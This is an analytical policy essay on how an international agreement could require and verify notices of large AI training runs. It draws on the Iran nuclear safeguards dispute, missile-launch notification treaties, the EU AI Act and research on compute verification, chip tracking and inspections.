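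The 1976 version of Code 3.1, quoted in an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment (2009), normally required a report at least 180 days before a plant was due to receive nuclear material. A state could therefore almost finish building a plant without telling the agency. This left inspectors too little time to prepare, and in 1992 the agency's board changed the rule. Under the modified Code 3.1, a state must supply preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build or authorises construction, whichever comes first.

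In 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran could answer that the 180-day deadline had not yet arrived. It accepted the modified code in February 2003 by an exchange of letters, but on 29 March 2007 it told the agency that it would return to the old version, arguing that its parliament had never ratified the new one. The agency replied that neither side could change the arrangements alone.

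On 21 September 2009 Iran informed the agency of a second enrichment plant, under construction inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France publicly announced that the plant existed. Iran said it had decided to build the plant in the second half of 2007 and would start operating it in 2011. Iran's notice was at least nine months early under the 180-day rule, which did not require it before July 2010, but about two years late under the modified rule.

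The agency also had satellite images showing construction at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. If Iran made the decision before March 2007, its notice was late even by its own reading of the law, because it had not yet withdrawn from the modified code. But only Iran held direct evidence of when it made the decision.

The legal position was less clear than either side claimed. According to the IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009), written before the disclosure of Fordow, Iran had acted inconsistently with the Subsidiary Arrangements. It had not supplied updated design information for a research reactor at Arak, and it had supplied none for a power plant at Darkhovin that its officials had publicly announced. But the adviser found it difficult to call this a breach of the safeguards agreement itself, because the agreement's phrase "as early as possible" is broad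 and the agency had for about two decades accepted the 180-day rule as satisfying it.

Arms Control Wonk's *Acton vs Joyner* (2010) summarises an exchange in which James Acton treated the arrangements as a binding contract between the agency and the state, while Dan Joyner concluded that they might have no legal force.

The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* records that UN Security Council resolutions from 2006 to 2010 came to include a duty to apply the disputed provision, the modified code. Iran applied it under the 2015 nuclear deal and stopped in February 2021. In a statement carried by its state news agency, IRNA (2024), Iran called the code a voluntary measure that it could drop after the United States left the deal. The IAEA's board, quoted in a report by the IAEA (2025), calls it "a legal obligation for Iran". In June 2025 Iran again denied that the code was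 a safeguards obligation, and the blog Soldier of the Pen (2025) objected that almost all states had accepted it.

An AI agreement could easily repeat this structure. The AI Act requires notice when "it becomes known" that a model will pass the threshold, but the instruction to estimate compute before pre-training is only in the non-binding guidelines. A treaty should put both the deadline and the duty to estimate in its main text, so that a party can't withdraw from them by letter.

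An agreement should use two triggers for notice. The decision to begin a run comes early but leaves little outside evidence, and others may not be able to observe the chips in use until the run starts, which is late for notice. Notice could be due 30 days before the run starts or two weeks after the developer reserves chips for it, whichever is earlier. The reservation leaves a dated contract or an internal booking.

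Iran also used the timing rule to resist inspection. It argued that, since it had returned to the old version of Code 3.1, the IAEA had no reason to schedule a visit to the unfinished Arak reactor. The IAEA answered that Code 3.1 governs when a state submits information, and that the agency's right to verify the design is continuous. An AI agreement should state expressly that a dispute about a deadline does not suspend the right to verify.

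### Runs that grow, continue or come to light late

A developer can estimate honestly and still use more compute than it planned, for instance because it extends a run that is going well. Under the EU rule, the two weeks start when the developer knows that the total will pass the threshold. With 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent of their top speed, a developer performs 10^25 FLOP in about three days and 4.8×10^25 in two weeks, so an overshoot could take a model to nearly five times the threshold before notice was due.

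The MIRI draft is stricter, requiring a party that discovers a run above the limits to report it and halt it until the agency allows it to resume. In the running example, pre-training costs about $8 million at the price used earlier, or roughly $350,000 a day. If the chips stood idle for a 30-day review, the delay would cost more than the run. That loss may be acceptable when enforcing a ban, but if developers only had a duty to notify, it would give them a strong reason to conceal an overshoot.

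A better rule would require advance notice of any run expected to bring a model above half the threshold, and an update within two or three days if the estimate rises by more than a fifth. The pre-training run in the example, at 8×10^24 FLOP, would require notice on its own, so other governments would already know about the model when the subsidiary's work took it over 10^25.

If training never formally ends, a deadline tied to the end of a run may never arrive. The European Commission treats a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model, so a single notice may have to cover all of it. The Commerce proposal handles continuous training well because its deadlines recur whether or not a run has finished. A treaty could combine the two approaches by requiring one notice before the first large run and a quarterly update for as long as the developer keeps training the model. The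 MIRI draft has a useful procedure for minor modifications, in which the agency approves a set of them in advance and the party reports each one when it makes it.

Sometimes nobody realises that a model should have been reported until customers are using it. Suppose a developer leaves out the compute used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning and calculates a total of 9.7×10^24 FLOP. Two months after release, an auditor corrects the total to 1.2×10^25. In the EU, the Commission could itself designate the model and fine the provider, whose duties would date from when the model met the condition. If the Commission designates a model below the threshold because of its capabilities, the duties begin only when the provider learns of the decision.

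That distinction would work well in a treaty. A developer that miscounted was late from the beginning, while one whose model proved unexpectedly capable had nothing to report earlier. In both cases, the agreement should set a new deadline that runs from the discovery and treat prompt correction more leniently than concealment. Otherwise, a company that finds an old mistake has good reason to hide it.

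### What missile-launch notices contain

The 1971 launch clause did not specify the length of notice. A May 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union requires at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, launch area and impact area for any launch of a long-range or submarine-launched strategic ballistic missile. The notice stays valid for four days from the planned date, so a short postponement needs no second message. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to give three days' notice before a five-day launch window. Under the 2002 Hague Code of Conduct, which is not legally binding, notices should include the general class of missile, the launch window, the launch area and the direction of flight.

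None of these notices describes how the missile works, which helps explain why governments keep sending them. When Russia suspended the New START treaty in 2023, it stopped the treaty's detailed data exchanges but said it would keep giving launch notices under the 1988 agreement.

A notice of AI training could have a period of validity, as launch notices do, perhaps 30 days from the planned start. It would need more detail than a launch notice, because the recipient can detect a launch anyway but may have no other information about a training run.

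### What a training notice should contain

The EU requires a notice to contain little more than a launch notice does. Under the guidelines, a provider gives its compute estimate to two significant figures and explains how it made the estimate. This is enough to show that a model has passed the threshold, but not to link it to related models or to a data centre. A useful notice between states would need about six items.

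| Item | What the recipient can do with it | Entry in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Connect runs by the same group of companies | The developer and its foreign subsidiary |
| Site | Match the notice with the host state's register | A home data centre, and a leased one with about 3,900 H100s |
| Planned compute and dates | Judge the size of the run and ask questions in time | 8×10^24 FLOP from 1 March, 4×10^24 from 1 April |
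| Model ancestry | Add up the compute behind related models | No earlier model; a distilled model will follow |
| Intended use | Compare the stated purpose with later conduct | A general-purpose model, for staff research before release |
| Changes | Keep the earlier entries up to date | Any new site, partner or use, or a much higher compute estimate |

These items reveal little about the developer's methods. A total of 1.2×10^25 FLOP could come from training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, or one with 400 billion parameters on 5 trillion. A model's ancestry is more sensitive, because it can show that a company built its product on a competitor's model.

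A party that believes its run is harmless should still report it and explain why it believes this. Under the AI Act, for example, a provider may argue in its notice that a model poses no systemic risk, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission agrees, the provider must notify it again when the facts behind that decision change substantially.

A government can only share information it has. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't require them to notify regulators either, and it sets no deadlines. Lee and Hedlin also find that supervision in China is spread across several bodies, some of which lack enough technical expertise.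 Each state would therefore need a domestic reporting law before it could fill in the table reliably.

### The cost of saying more

The MIRI draft requires far more than these six items. In both versions, the report must include all training code, and the agency's staff must have supervised access to all the data. The paper's version also requires the training data in the report. The staff may request any further documents.

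The drafters require this disclosure because their agency decides whether a run may go ahead. In the paper's version, inspectors must also confirm that the code uses only approved techniques, which they could not do from a compute figure. Notification alone doesn't require this judgement, so it doesn't justify the same disclosure.

Training code is also among the most valuable things a developer owns. A leak would hurt the developer, because a rival could use the code to train a better model with the same chips. It would also weaken the agreement, because a group too small to be covered might reach the same capability while staying below the threshold.

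The two versions of the draft protect this material differently. In the online text, the agency shares information about declared runs only if it finds a violation. This protects secrets, but other governments learn nothing from an ordinary notice, which defeats much of the purpose of a notification agreement. In the paper's version, the agency shares information about declared runs with the United States and China, and Article IV does not exclude the code. Companies in each country would have to assume that the other country's government might receive their methods.

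A treaty notice should contain less than the domestic report behind it, especially about security measures. Under the Commerce proposal, the government would have asked companies how they protected their training runs and model weights, who possessed the weights, and what their safety tests had found. A government can reasonably ask its own companies these questions and keep the answers confidential, as Commerce promised to do. But forwarding the answers to a rival government would help it steal the model.

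Even the location of a data centre has some value to an attacker, although the largest sites are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues note that the START I treaty of 1991 handled a similar problem with a classified agreement, under which the two sides exchanged coordinates and site diagrams for their strategic arms. AI notices could likewise go only to named offices, with no public register. The paperwork would take little time. The Commerce Department estimated that its rule would take 5,000 hours a year in total across all the companies concerned, and it expected there to be no more than 15 such companies.

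### Disclosure in stages

The parties can keep the first notice short and reserve sensitive details for cases that raise a question. Under the Federal Register text, a company would first send a short email, then answer the department's questions within 30 days and any requests for clarification within seven. Under the EU's code of practice, companies also provide some documentation only when the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, asks for it. The code's transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) says each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only items that are "strictly necessary" at the time.

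In a treaty, the six items could go to every party. A party that found a discrepancy, such as a medical model trained on a huge general text dataset, could ask for the categories of training data or a fuller account of the model's ancestry. Inspectors would examine code and data at the developer's site only if the answers did not settle the matter. The paper version of the MIRI draft forbids inspectors to remove storage devices or data, which is a suitable safeguard for this last stage.

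A party could stall at each stage by disputing whether the information was necessary. The time limits therefore have to fit the length of a run. Suppose notice arrives 30 days before pre-training starts, another government sends questions on day 10, and the developer's government has 30 days to reply. The answers are due on day 40, ten days into a 23-day run. With a 14-day limit, they would be due on day 24, while the developer could still postpone the start.

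## Checking that notifications are accurate and complete

When one party sends a notice, the others have to decide whether to believe it. Nuclear inspectors check whether a state's declarations are both correct and complete. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret uranium enrichment programme, although the IAEA's routine checks of Iraq's declared material had found nothing wrong. A party to an AI agreement could likewise report the right figures for one training run and leave another unreported.

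*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that RAND released before formal peer review, describes two checks for accuracy and two for completeness. For accuracy, a verifier has to establish that the declared work took place as described, and that the model, data and code have the properties the rules require. For completeness, the verifier has to establish that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that nobody has a large collection of hidden chips. A cheater will choose whichever check is easiest to defeat, so strengthening the other three adds little. Small omissions can also add up across the checks, so Baker and colleagues suggest giving each check a stricter limit than the agreement as a whole.

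Not every duty needs all four checks. To confirm that a register of chip clusters is complete, the verifier only has to look for missing clusters. The verifier also needs evidence of how companies used the registered clusters if the duty is to report training.

Baker and colleagues designed their methods for thousands of high-end chips working for several months. In the running example, the subsidiary's run uses about 3,900 H100s for 30 days, which is near the bottom of that range. The MIRI draft's reporting level of 10^22 FLOP is far below the range.

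### Checking a declared run

Suppose a notice lists the subsidiary's run as 4×10^24 FLOP. The verifier can begin with chip-hours. Electricity meters on the servers would show when the chips were working. Over 30 days, 3,900 chips supply 2.8 million chip-hours. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of top speed, the declared run would have used all of those hours, leaving none for other work.

The check can fail if that percentage is wrong. If the chips actually ran at 50 per cent, the declared work took 24 days, and they could have performed another 10^24 FLOP in the remaining six. Baker and colleagues report that the percentage can range from below 1 to around 90, depending on the work and the hardware. They propose that the verifier assume a speed close to the best achievable in practice, so that a developer can't gain hidden time by running its chips faster than the verifier expected.

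Chip-hours show how much work was possible but not what the work was. Showing that takes records the developer can't rewrite later. Training software regularly saves checkpoints, and the developer can calculate a hash of each one, which is a short code derived from the file's contents. Any change to the file produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. By handing over hashes of the checkpoints, code and data as the run proceeds, the developer commits to one version of those files without revealing their contents.

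The verifier then picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random and repeats the training between them in a data centre that both sides trust. The verifier supplies and guards the computers so that it can trust the result. The developer's side controls the building and limits what leaves it, ideally to a pass or fail.

Finally, the verifier compares the repeated result with the recorded one. The two may differ slightly even if the developer was honest, because chips round off numbers and may add them in a different order each time. For inference, Baker and colleagues identify six sources of this variation and a fairly simple remedy for each, such as using whole-number arithmetic. For training, they cite experiments in which the random differences were small compared with the signs of a false record.

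The verifier doesn't need to repeat much of the run. If 5 per cent of the segments are false, 60 random samples have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them:

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

If the run were divided into 1,000 segments, those samples would take 2.4×10^23 FLOP, or two weeks on 500 H100s at 40 per cent of top speed. Dividing it into 10,000 segments would cut that to a day and a half, but the developer would have to save ten times as many checkpoints.

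Random sampling is likely to miss false segments if a record contains only a few, so Baker and colleagues would add consistency tests that take little compute and can be run on every segment. The verifier also needs to know that nobody could have produced a matching record without doing the work it describes. One of the best safeguards is to make the developer use the training data in a random order that the verifier can confirm, so that the developer can't arrange the data to reach a prepared result. Researchers have tested these safeguards in only a few experiments. The random order is also incompatible with reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own data during training, as the subsidiary's model does.

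### Methods that exist and methods that need work

Baker and colleagues group the available methods into six layers. In principle, each layer could check an agreement by itself, so using several gives some protection if one fails.

| Layer | How it works | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips keep signed records of what they run | Basic versions exist, but are probably not secure against a state |
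| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data that passes between chips | Nobody has solved how to analyse the data, and the strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
| Sensors and re-running | Meters estimate the total work, and a trusted data centre repeats samples of it | Needs sensors, trusted data centres and better tests for false records |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report false or missing declarations | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
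| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | States use their own satellites, agents and interception | In use already, but other countries can't easily check the findings |

The chip features would give the most precise evidence, but a hardware flaw can be impossible to repair after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Sensors and some network taps could be added to existing chips, so they look more practical for an agreement's first years. The layers that rely on people also protect the technical ones, because anyone who tampers with a chip or a meter probably needs help from colleagues who might report it.

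In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that inspectors with access to the sites could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. They expected most other methods to need years of research. The main exception was a secure processor attached to existing AI chips to monitor them. They thought engineers could design and test one version of it in under two years.

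Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. Their estimate rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that distributed training works almost as well as training in one place and that algorithms improve rapidly.

Both estimates depend on somebody funding the work. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in grants for the monitoring hardware in 2024, and another $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for a wider group of hardware projects. Unless spending has risen a great deal since then, the five years of work have hardly begun.

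### Telling training from inference

A verifier may know how heavily chips were used without knowing whether they were training a model or running one. Chips that train a model together exchange large updates, while chips that serve a chatbot mostly receive and send short pieces of text. This leads to different patterns of power use and network traffic, which software can try to classify.

Scher and Thiergart expect a state's work to be difficult to classify if the state is trying to disguise it. Temporary access to the code would help, because inspectors could record what training and inference look like at that site. They see more promise in a physical limit, which would divide chips into groups with fast connections inside each group and a very slow connection to everything else.

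Their example is a group of 128 chips. If these were H100s running the main model from the running example at 20 per cent of top speed, they would process about 63,000 tokens a second. At four bytes per token, that is a quarter of a megabyte a second, so a one-megabyte-a-second connection would be ample. To take part in conventional training with other groups, the same chips would have to send an update for all 200 billion parameters after every step. At two bytes per parameter, each update would be 400 gigabytes and take more than four days to send over that connection.

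This limit would be less effective against methods that exchange updates only occasionally. It also wouldn't prevent a group from training a model alone. In a year, 128 H100s running at 40 per cent of top speed can perform 1.6×10^24 FLOP, which is above the threshold for the MIRI draft's ban but far below the hypothetical agreement's threshold of 10^25.

Reinforcement learning causes a more basic problem. More than half of the subsidiary's compute goes into generating attempts at tasks, and the chips that do this produce text and send it elsewhere, as a chatbot's chips do. Even an inspector who labelled every chip-hour correctly would record that part as inference. The main model's training total would then appear just under the threshold, although the agreement might count the subsidiary's whole run.

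Baker and colleagues consider the division into training and inference too coarse for most rules, particularly as developers generate more synthetic data. The verifier also needs to know where the outputs went. An agreement could require developers to record whether each large block of inference was for customers, staff or training another model. Inspectors could compare those records with the training data that the developer has committed to. Text generated for training should appear in that data unless the developer discarded it.

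### What evidence could establish each trigger

The triggers discussed earlier differ in how much evidence they leave. In the table, "good" means that an outsider with access could settle most cases, "fair" means that they could settle some, and "poor" means that they would depend mainly on the developer's word. The last column shows which ratings follow a published assessment and which are inferences.

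| Trigger | Best evidence | Rating | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster size | Chip counts, serial numbers, cameras | Good | Inspectors can count chips now, at sites they know about | Scher and Thiergart |
| Compute | Chip-hours, meters, repeated samples | Fair now, good if the research succeeds | Estimates of chip speed leave a wide margin | Baker and colleagues |
| Capability | Tests on the developer's own model | Fair | Testers must confirm they have the right model, and the tests are immature | Scher and Thiergart |
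| Model ancestry | Starting parameters, checkpoints, training data | Fair | Reused parameters are easier to trace than text from another model | Inference |
| Common control | Company registers, contracts, payments | Fair | Ownership leaves documents, but an informal understanding may not | Inference |
| Internal use | Chip logs, accounts from staff | Poor | Work for staff and work for customers can look the same from outside | Inference |
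| Purpose | Training data, model size, later use | Poor | Evidence can contradict a stated purpose but rarely proves one | Inference |

A developer could submit a weaker model for a capability test than the one it uses. To prevent this, Scher and Thiergart would run the test in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. The verifier could then confirm that the tested model's parameters match those of the model in use. Scher and Thiergart expect simple versions of this method to be available soon, but doubt that current chips are secure enough to resist a state.

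To check whether a model was derived from an earlier one, the most useful segment of training to repeat would be the beginning. If the verifier can confirm that the parameters started as random numbers, the developer did not copy them from an earlier model. If they started at values that already work, the developer has to explain where those values came from. This check wouldn't reveal distillation, which leaves its traces in the training data instead.

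Based on the ratings, cluster size and compute are better triggers for a notification duty than purpose or internal use. Governments can still report purpose and internal use in the notice, and a false statement there may be discovered later. But if a duty applied only to training for a particular purpose, a government could avoid it by claiming a different purpose, which nobody else could check.

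### False alarms and disputes

A false alarm occurs when a check suggests a breach although the notice was accurate under the agreed counting rules. Suppose the verifier assumes that the subsidiary's chips reached 50 per cent of top speed when they actually reached 40. A fifth of the chip time would then seem to be missing, enough for a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP. Counting rules can also cause false alarms. If the developer repeated its forward pass during pre-training, sensors might correctly indicate 1.07×10^25 operations while the notice correctly gives 8×10^24.

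Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help a developer reach the assumed speed, perhaps for a fee, since more efficient chips would lower the developer's costs. The agreement should also require notices to state how often the software repeats calculations, which would explain the second discrepancy before anyone raised it.

False alarms could easily outnumber real breaches. Suppose that in one year parties report 200 runs honestly and one falsely, and that a check wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest reports and has a 90 per cent chance of catching the false one. On average, the check will produce ten false alarms and 0.9 correct ones, so only about one alarm in 12 will be real. Whoever runs the check should therefore ask the party to explain a flagged report before accusing it of a breach.

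Baker and colleagues describe a series of increasingly severe responses. A verifier could ask for clarification, preferably through a standing commission of experts, and then investigate the site or training run more closely. It could then demand access that the agreement doesn't normally allow, ask for the chips to be switched off during the inquiry, or seek a partial penalty. For a notification agreement, the response should rarely go beyond a closer investigation, because switching off a large cluster could harm its owner more than the missing notice harmed anyone else.

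Some disputes will remain after an investigation because the parties disagree about what a term means, and more measurements can't settle those. The verifier could report what it measured, with a margin of error, and leave the parties to decide whether the facts amount to a breach. The IAEA similarly refers apparent breaches to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) also recommends that the parties agree in advance which forms of cheating to test for, use independent teams to repeat the tests, and publish the range of uncertainty even if the methods stay secret.

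It may also be unclear whether to blame a company, its cloud provider or the government. Baker and colleagues suggest that cloud companies and host governments should usually notice a violation before an outside verifier does. Suspicion then falls on the company, and also on the host government if it did not report the violation. This is another reason to require notices from both the host state and the developer's state.

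### Looking for undeclared activity

Checks on declared runs will not find an undeclared cluster. Scher and Thiergart propose looking for such clusters by tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret buildings. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record the chips at the factory and then check random samples of them until the owners destroy the chips. Chips sold before the agreement would be harder to track because their owners would have to account for them retroactively.

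Even a small gap in these records would matter. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. If 1 per cent of the lower figure went missing, those 15,000 chips could perform 10^25 FLOP in about 20 days at 40 per cent of top speed. The records could provide much stronger evidence against a missing cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips than against one of this size.

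Power use is a second source of evidence. With cooling and other equipment, 15,000 H100s draw roughly 20 megawatts, which a grid operator would notice. But many factories use as much, so power use only helps inspectors decide where to look. Satellite images, including infrared ones that show heat, have the same limitation. Baker and colleagues treat these methods, along with financial audits and records from equipment suppliers, as supplements because a determined state could get around each of them.

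Staff may know about a hidden project even if no instrument detects it. Published papers list 287 contributors for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini, and they leave out many people who build and maintain data centres. Baker and colleagues propose that relevant employees regularly visit an office secured by the verifier. Every visit would last the same time so that nobody could identify who had reported something. Employees would read the parts of a declaration about their own work and say whether they were true. Rewards could help, as they have in American financial regulation, where the Securities and Exchange Commission awarded $600 million to whistleblowers in 2023. To discourage invented claims, the verifier would pay only after independently confirming a report.

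It isn't clear how well this would work against a state that confined a project to a small, loyal and closely watched group. The method may also weaken as AI systems take over more of the research, because fewer people will know what a developer is doing.

National intelligence agencies can check notifications without the other side's cooperation. The IAEA has often learned of violations from them, and several governments knew about Iran's plant at Fordow before Iran declared it. However, a government may have to expose its source to persuade others that its evidence is sound. Smaller parties would largely have to trust the United States and China to watch each other.

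An agreement can also let a party demand an inspection of a suspect site at short notice, known as a challenge inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its parties this right, but none of them used it in the convention's first 25 years. According to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, challenge inspections tend to go unused when the suspected state has a powerful protector. They therefore want unusual patterns of computing to trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to make the accusation. Because the checks may produce many false alarms, it would be safer for an automatic trigger to lead first to a request for an explanation, and to an inspection only if the answer is inadequate.

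### What past inspection clauses show

Andersson Sundén and colleagues based their June 2026 article for Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. They analysed the database at a two-day event in April attended by about 60 arms control professionals, researchers and students.

In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases and used inspectors from an international body in 4.9 per cent. Treaties with more members used international inspectors in 47.4 per cent of cases. International bodies were eight or nine times as likely to use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals. All ten clauses that protected states' own surveillance methods from interference, and all seven that prohibited concealment, were in two-party treaties.

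Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new international inspectorate for a treaty with many parties. The inspectorate would rely mainly on continuous monitoring of power grids, chip exports and cloud services, and would send inspectors when something looked wrong.

The data support that recommendation only weakly. The percentages are consistent with 3 of 61 mechanisms in two-party treaties and 18 of 38 in the others, so the tenfold difference depends on a very small count for two-party treaties. Several mechanisms can come from the same treaty, so they aren't independent choices. More than half of the mechanisms in larger treaties did not use international inspectors. Most importantly, the database records what negotiators wrote, and the article doesn't measure whether these arrangements caught any violations.

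The article acknowledges that the comparison with AI has problems. The same chips can train a medical model or a tool for cyberattacks, so an inspector can't simply look for a forbidden substance. Inspectors at the international nuclear and chemical agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The methods would also need revising far more often than those for chemical weapons.

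Precedent suggests mutual inspection for a notification agreement between only the United States and China. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and checked what left its gates, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Permanent inspectors would suit a few very large data centres but would be impractical for hundreds of smaller ones.

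### Whether a rival would simply cheat

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, think that no arrangement of this sort would restrain China. They say that US courts and regulators would make companies obey a treaty, while China's ruling party would ensure that companies there didn't have to, so only the United States would be bound. They compare this with Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and with Soviet conduct under Cold War agreements.

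They also consider verification almost impossible. The same model can draft a legal document and a fraudulent email on the same day, with no change that an inspector could see. In their view, inspectors cannot examine computing time, model parameters or engineering talent. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the section containing this passage and that they edited it, but this does not affect whether the argument is right.

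The main studies of verification appeared before Dodge and Hochberg's article, so they don't answer it directly, but they address some of its claims. Baker and colleagues show that inspectors could measure chip-hours with fairly ordinary equipment, so the article's claim that computing time is beyond inspection is too strong. Dodge and Hochberg have a better case about parameters, which anyone can copy, and about how a model behaves from one hour to the next. A notice of training avoids most of the difficulty about behavior because it concerns how the developer made the model.

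Dodge and Hochberg's evidence of weak enforcement includes a fraud case in Singapore over servers with restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review that found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking access to such chips through cloud services. These cases show that chips and computing time can escape official control. But their alternative, in which the United States and its allies tighten export controls on hardware, cloud access and chips already sold, would also fail if governments could not track where chips are and who uses them.

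The strongest objection is that the pressure to comply is unequal, and better instruments would only partly answer it. American employees can speak to journalists and go to court much more easily than Chinese ones, so personnel-based checks would probably expose more American violations. Meters, chip counts and repeated training runs depend less on a country's politics, which is a good reason to develop them. A compliant state also loses much less under a notification agreement than under a limit, because it can keep training whatever it likes.

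Daley is sceptical for different reasons. In early 1963, during talks on banning nuclear tests, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Scientists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each government based its number on how much doubt it could accept and how much spying it would allow, rather than on seismology. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that would have required inspections.

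Daley expects AI to make verification harder. A verifier who checks a training run may also learn how quickly a country can assemble chips and which sites do military work, and future AI tools will extract more from the same records. Better tools can therefore make agreement less likely, because a government that fears what verifiers could learn will restrict their access. The fewer checks they can make, the more easily domestic critics can argue that the agreement is unverifiable. Meeting those objections requires more access, which increases the fear of spying.

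Trusted data centres and protected parts of chips are meant to break this cycle by releasing only a verdict. Harack and colleagues think such tools can protect secrets on a large scale. Daley is right that nobody has yet shown they would do so against a hostile state, and he notes that promising work on limiting disclosure has covered only six narrow tasks. The two sides are close on what to do next, because Daley also wants governments, laboratories and chip companies to test the methods together before they negotiate. Scientists did this for two decades before the comprehensive nuclear test ban treaty of 1996, though AI is changing too fast to wait that long.

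### The value of notices without full verification

For the next few years, any agreement would have to rely mostly on registers, inspections, staff and intelligence. Daley argues that advance declarations with limited monitoring could still be worthwhile, because they reduce the risk that one side is surprised by the other's progress and reacts in alarm. His example goes further than an exchange of notices, since it includes a ban on undeclared runs and a joint technical office. It also assumes that neither country expects a small lead to become permanent. A government that did expect this would have little reason to warn its rival.

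Notices also make later evidence more useful. If an intelligence agency finds an unknown cluster today, its owner has broken no promise. Under a notification agreement, the missing notice would itself be a breach, and an employee would have a specific statement to compare with the facts. Repeated cheating would become risky even if each check were weak. With a 30 per cent chance of discovering any one hidden run, other governments would have a 76 per cent chance of discovering at least one of four, provided that the chances are independent:

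1 − 0.7^4 ≈ 0.76

Other governments may discover a run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, which, as Daley points out, gives them information but no warning. Notices can also do harm if the recipients believe them too readily. A state could build trust by accurately reporting its commercial runs for years while hiding a military one. A rival that had reduced its intelligence work in response would be worse off than with no agreement.

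A notification agreement is still worth having even with incomplete verification, as long as the parties don't treat unverified notices as proof. They could start by registering the largest clusters and declaring the biggest training runs, which inspectors can partly check with existing methods, and add repeated samples once a trusted data centre exists. The same evidence would be too weak to support a ban, because a state that obeyed the ban could fall behind a rival that secretly kept training.
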